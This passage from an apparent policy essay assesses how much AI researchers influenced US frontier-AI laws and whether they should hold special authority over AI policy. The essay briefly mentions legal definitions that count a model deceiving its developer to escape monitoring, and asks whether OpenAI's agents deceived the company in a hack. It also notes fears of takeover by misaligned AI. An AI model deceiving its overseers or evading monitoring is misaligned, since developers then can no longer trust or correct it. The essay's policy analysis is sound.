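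The incident rules are narrower than they look. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in losses. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also counts if it happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face hack would have qualified. Nobody died, so that might have depended on whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company and how much the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

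Companies also have to assess the risks of models they use only internally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made them publish these assessments, something no major developer was then doing. New York and Illinois instead ask for a confidential summary every three months, so officials will learn about some dangers that the public and most researchers will not.

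Illinois made the largest addition by requiring a yearly audit of whether each large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor must be independent and have no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit. This requirement partly answers the objection that companies judge their own safety work, but the auditor does not assess whether the framework is strict enough.

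Researchers' influence on these two laws was mostly indirect. Legislators in both states copied California's definitions and duties, which Li's group had done much to shape. Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended outside assessment, and the original SB 1047 had included audits, but that doesn't prove Illinois got the idea from either. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so companies have a strong reason to follow the rules everywhere.

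### Federal policy

Researchers had much less influence in Washington. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development. His administration saw AI mainly as a contest with China and treated state rules as an obstacle to winning it.

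In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Researchers had opposed the ban, but so had governors, child-safety campaigners and musicians, so the vote does not show that senators had listened to researchers. In December Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a plan the following year, the White House again asked Congress to override state laws, including those on AI development.

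In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. This was a much stronger intervention than anything in SB 1047, which would not have required a company to get permission to release a model.

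The order came two months after Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could find software flaws. The company's researchers may have influenced officials by demonstrating that ability, but the timing alone does not prove it. Officials can use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals without accepting Hinton's or Bengio's view that people might lose control of AI.

The day after the order, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, published a proposal for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the proposal "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt the main ideas of the three state laws and then stop states from making their own. If Congress agreed, rules that began with researchers in California would apply to the whole country, but states could no longer add stricter ones, as Illinois had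 done with audits.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Lobbyists had less success against the state laws of 2025 and 2026 than against SB 1047. GovTech reported that some of the largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against SB 53, but Newsom signed it. Lobbying may have affected the details of laws more than whether they passed. The lower fines in New York are consistent with this, though nobody has shown that lobbying caused the reduction. According to the Daily Herald, the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, blamed lobbying for the lack of a federal law, saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". He was a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, so his explanation is not neutral.

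In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI was the deciding issue for few voters, except in some local races and ballot measures, but that a strong federal AI law had become much more likely. Candidates had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. If the new Congress passes a law, researchers' warnings about catastrophe will be only one of the likely causes. Judging the influence of those warnings will require checking whether the law includes anything that researchers asked for and voters did not.

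In the table below, "strong" means at least two of the three kinds of evidence, "moderate" means one kind or a clear indirect link, and "weak" means there is little evidence beyond timing.

| Measure | Evidence of researcher influence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and UK institute | Strong | Sunak quoted the extinction statement, and researchers advised and staffed the taskforce |
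| SB 1047 as passed | Strong | A researcher's organisation sponsored it, and Wiener amended it after Anthropic's requests |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Moderate | Politicians cited Li, and Newsom chose her to help design new rules, but lobbying was intense |
| SB 53 | Strong | Officials credited the expert report, and Wiener added matching duties |
| RAISE Act | Moderate | New York adopted much of California's text |
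| SB 315 | Moderate | Illinois used the same model, but the origin of its audit rule is unclear |
| Federal policy, 2025–26 | Weak | Competition with China and national security explain most of it |

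## Should AI researchers have special authority over AI policy?

By late 2026, AI researchers had helped write one state bill and shaped much of another that became law. Whether they should have so much influence depends on what policymakers have to decide.

Most decisions about AI require understanding how the systems work (for example, how often a model's safeguards fail), predicting what people will do with them and who will gain or suffer, and judging which risks are acceptable. AI researchers are the experts on how the systems work. Some also know a lot about the effects on society, but economists, doctors and trade unionists often know more. Nobody learns from technical training how much risk other people should bear.

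### Whether to delay a release

Suppose a company has finished a model that would help hospitals but might also help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator has to decide whether to delay its release for three months while engineers improve its safeguards.

| Kind of knowledge | What the regulator asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How much would three months of work improve the safeguards? | They would fail half as often |
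| Social | How likely is an attack using the model, and how many people would it kill? | 1 in 1,000, and 20,000 people |
| Social | What would people lose by waiting? | Hospitals would save 15 fewer lives |
| Value | Should we accept those 15 deaths to make a rare disaster less likely? | No test can settle this |

If halving the failures also halves the chance of an attack, the delay reduces that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, the delay prevents 10 deaths but leads to 15 others. A regulator who only counts expected deaths would release the model now. Another might accept the same figures and still delay, because a catastrophe does damage beyond its death toll or because the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

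Technical findings can still change the decision. If the engineers learn that the extra work would stop nine in ten attacks, the delay would prevent 18 deaths on average, and the first regulator would change her mind. But this estimate also includes a guess about how attackers will behave, since a determined one may keep trying until the safeguards fail.

Values affect the technical part too. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. A company that waited for proof of the danger could have run the same tests and added no safeguards. Regulators should therefore ask testers for failure rates and margins of error, not just whether a model is "safe".

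Amodei's November 2026 proposal to wait 60 to 90 days involves the same mixture. Engineers can say what they would learn about a new model in that time, but they have no special knowledge of how much progress the public should give up for it. Karpf's objection to letting the leading company set the pace is strongest on that point. Amodei's plan partly addresses the objection because it would let the government block training or releases.

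### The case for authority

Researchers often find a fault before anyone else knows to look for it. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms from about 100 companies. Nearly all the algorithms produced false matches more than 100 times as often for Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe, a disparity that a police officer could not have discovered from one wrong match.

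Researchers at AI companies also know things that outsiders do not. *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, discusses a report commissioned by the US State Department. The report drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and many of them were worried about safety. As companies publish less, their staff may be the only people who know about a danger.

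Researchers can refuse to build something. Refusing gives them control over their own work and some bargaining power, but it doesn't entitle them to decide what everyone else may build or use.

These are good reasons for officials to listen to researchers and protect those who speak up, but weaker reasons to let researchers decide policy. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about the risks of an operation, but she still needs the patient's consent.

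Bengio takes a similar view. In his reply to people who dismiss AI safety, he says that experts' estimates of extinction risk are an important signal, because they reflect intuitions built up over a career, but are not enough to drive policy. He also thinks it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that elected governments, not chief executives, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish openly.

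American courts once gave scientists something close to a veto on a narrow question. John Larson used his version of the polygraph on a theft case in 1921. After a murder trial the following year, courts began to require that scientists generally accept a method before a jury could hear its results. This rule helped keep the polygraph out of trials, but it let in some bad evidence of other kinds, and in 1993 the Supreme Court gave judges more of the responsibility for deciding what to admit. Employers had no such rule. In 1983 a research office of Congress found only limited evidence that polygraphs worked, and estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for employment alone.

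A similar rule for AI might stop a court from relying on a model's output until scientists accepted the tests behind it. That would give researchers the authority to judge whether the model works, and leave others to decide whether a court should use it at all.

### Who counts as an expert?

A *Nature* editorial quotes Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI. She says that letters by technology leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert", which is another example of Gieryn's boundary work. If computer scientists write the best-known letter about jobs and propaganda, readers may assume that these are subjects for computer scientists.

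One reply is that anyone can write a letter, and that whether people can control a very capable machine is partly a technical question. This reply works for the question of control but is less convincing about jobs, because journalists and ministers give some letters more attention than others.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how one influential group of experts formed in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The group's members are interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. The researchers call the group an epistemic community, meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four of the community's activities: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Because members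 work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching decision-makers.

Ahmed started the research in 2022, when the since-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she told Hendrix (2024) that some of this money bought computer science professors a term off teaching, and that they accepted it as an ordinary grant without looking into its purpose. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society added that non-profits that share the community's views spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. On Overthink, Ahmed said that community members post research on forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly.

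This affects how strongly the community's agreement supports its conclusions, though it doesn't make its arguments wrong. Agreement among 100 researchers is strong evidence if they reached the same conclusion through separate work, but it may count for little more than a few opinions if they all read the same few books and took grants from the same funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a trade-off in which researchers escaped the baggage of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is probably criticism from people outside the circle.

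Still, the community is less uniform than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, although many of the experts did see a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. Not everyone who shares the community's fears got them from it, either. Hinton, for example, reached his conclusion by comparing computers with brains.

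*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Black racism, makes a harsher criticism. It draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics tradition. Such a history might explain a blind spot, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is dangerous. The paper also complains, more usefully, that companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. Every threshold in a framework contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 require companies to follow their frameworks but let them decide how much risk to accept.

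### Hype, capture and distraction

*Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doomsday helps technology companies, because making AI sound all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it and investors to fund it, and weakens the case for regulation. People who suspect regulatory capture fear almost the opposite, that the warnings will lead to regulation. Both can be true of one company at different times, since it might impress investors first and later ask for rules that burden its competitors. De et al. (2026) worry more generally that safety becomes "a strategic discourse" when the actors with the most resources shape what the public and regulators think.

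People usually reply that a claim can be true even if somebody profits from it. They are right, and judging people by their motives would disqualify nearly everyone. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists complained that hype made people hope for or fear more than specialists could deliver, yet many admitted to exaggerating a little to win funding. Bengio points out that many of the people who want AI to develop faster are very rich or work for the industry's lobbies.

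A proposed rule is easier to judge than the motives behind it. A $10 million licence would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but would ruin a start-up that earns $5 million. A large company that asks for such a licence deserves suspicion. Regulatory capture is a less plausible explanation for a rule that, like California's, puts its heaviest duties only on the largest companies, unless those companies also get to write the tests.

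Critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms can point to the Black men whom American police wrongly arrested after errors in face recognition. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that thousands of police forces can buy such software without oversight. Bengio's best answer is that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want governments to protect the public, so they should work together. He adds that many proposed laws cover both kinds of harm.

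The three state laws on frontier AI, however, require companies to report incidents linked to catastrophe, which would not include a wrongful arrest. The distraction objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of what legislators put into a particular law than as a reason for researchers not to warn people. Open letters can also give officials the wrong idea of what AI researchers care about. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, few researchers put extinction first, but almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

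### The record of self-policing

Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that voluntary moratoriums have "rarely (if ever) proven sufficient", especially after a technology leaves the laboratory. Besides recombinant DNA, they discuss medical research. In 1974, after the public learned that researchers had abused Black men in the long-running Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama, Congress required local boards to review federally funded research on people. Each board had to include at least one member to represent non-scientific concerns. The boards could be frustratingly bureaucratic, but research continued.

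Aidinoff and Kaiser chose a few well-known cases, so their work cannot be used to estimate how often self-policing fails. Self-policing can also be useful even if it is not sufficient, because a voluntary pause gives officials time to write rules. But their cases do show that scientists tend to fail to predict how society will respond. Physicists did not foresee the secrecy system that officials built around their work, and biologists did not foresee how Cambridge residents would react.

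### The certainty trough

When technical experts advise governments, it helps to know which of them to believe. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, described how people's confidence in a technology varies with how closely they know it. The people who produce the technical knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know how many judgements went into it. People one step away, such as managers who depend on the technology but did not build it, are the most confident. People who distrust it or prefer a rival are the least confident. The "trough" is the dip in uncertainty among the second group.

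If this is true of AI, officials should give more weight to an engineer's doubts than to an executive's confidence. Some evidence supports it. Galanos found that public figures with no technical background had driven much of the talk of utopia and doom. He quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who thought that philosophers and other outsiders believed most strongly in AI because distance can create a "web of enchantment." But both were writing about the years before ChatGPT, when fewer leading researchers were warning of AI's dangers.

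Other evidence counts against giving AI researchers special authority. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* criticises the people who built the technology for predicting that self-driving cars were imminent and that whole professions would soon be obsolete, though it grants that they had proved sceptics wrong before. Ng and LeCun, also insiders, dismissed the danger with great confidence.

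It can also be hard to say who is closest to a technology. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She could not easily separate a model's producers from its users, because several groups contributed to each model, and the modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting its flaws. Large AI models raise the same difficulty because one team trains the model on text, another adjusts its behaviour and a third builds the safeguards. An outsider who spends a month trying to break the model may know more about its failures than any of those teams.

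O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from MacKenzie's trough that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. The advice is sensible, but the trough is about people's distance from a technology, which is different from their stake in it. An engineer who owns shares in her company, for example, is close to the technology and also has a stake in it. Officials need to ask separately how an adviser knows something and what the adviser stands to gain.

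To test MacKenzie's certainty trough properly, someone could ask the engineers, managers and investors behind a new model to predict a range for each of its test results. If the pattern holds, the managers and investors will give narrower ranges than the engineers, and the results will fall outside the managers' and investors' ranges more often.

### Using advice without handing over the decision

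Advisory panels are good at summarising evidence. The International AI Safety Report, for example, summarises it for governments. A 2003 review by the US National Academies helped keep the polygraph out of courtrooms. Panels also choose which questions to ask, so a panel of only computer scientists may overlook what a nurse or a police officer would notice. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend a mixed membership and repeated reviews, because people find new uses for a technology after the first review.

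Independent evaluators can measure what a panel can only discuss. Bengio suggests that regulators rely on non-profit organisations that compete to design better tests. The regulator would have to choose among them, because evaluators chosen by companies might compete to be lenient. Measurements also achieve little if nobody has to act on them. After NIST exposed the bias in face recognition, police forces could still buy the software. NIST's figures also couldn't settle what to do next. Some scholars wanted companies to train the software on more varied faces, while others thought this would only expose more people to surveillance.

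Disclosure helps officials judge the advice they get. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which safety researchers would document their work, share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check a small, influential community. Policy advisers should also declare their grants, shares and job offers. That requirement would have made the professors with time off teaching look into where the money came from. Material that is too dangerous to publish, such as a method of getting round a weapons filter, should be shown only to the regulator.

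Public deliberation deals most directly with how much risk is acceptable. In the 1970s the citizens' board in Cambridge asked for regular inspections of laboratories, which the federal guidelines did not require. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey shows that a dialogue about AI is possible, since researchers and the British public picked the same three main harms. But 28 per cent of the public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 9 per cent of researchers. Researchers' judgement therefore cannot simply replace the public's when a decision depends on how much risk to accept.

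A citizens' panel could not meet before every release, but it could meet once a year to say how much delay people would accept in exchange for a given reduction in risk. Evaluators would then measure each model's risk, and an elected government would apply the panel's answer or explain to voters why it had not. In the hospital example, the regulator would know before the company finished training the model whether the public would accept 15 likely deaths in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster.
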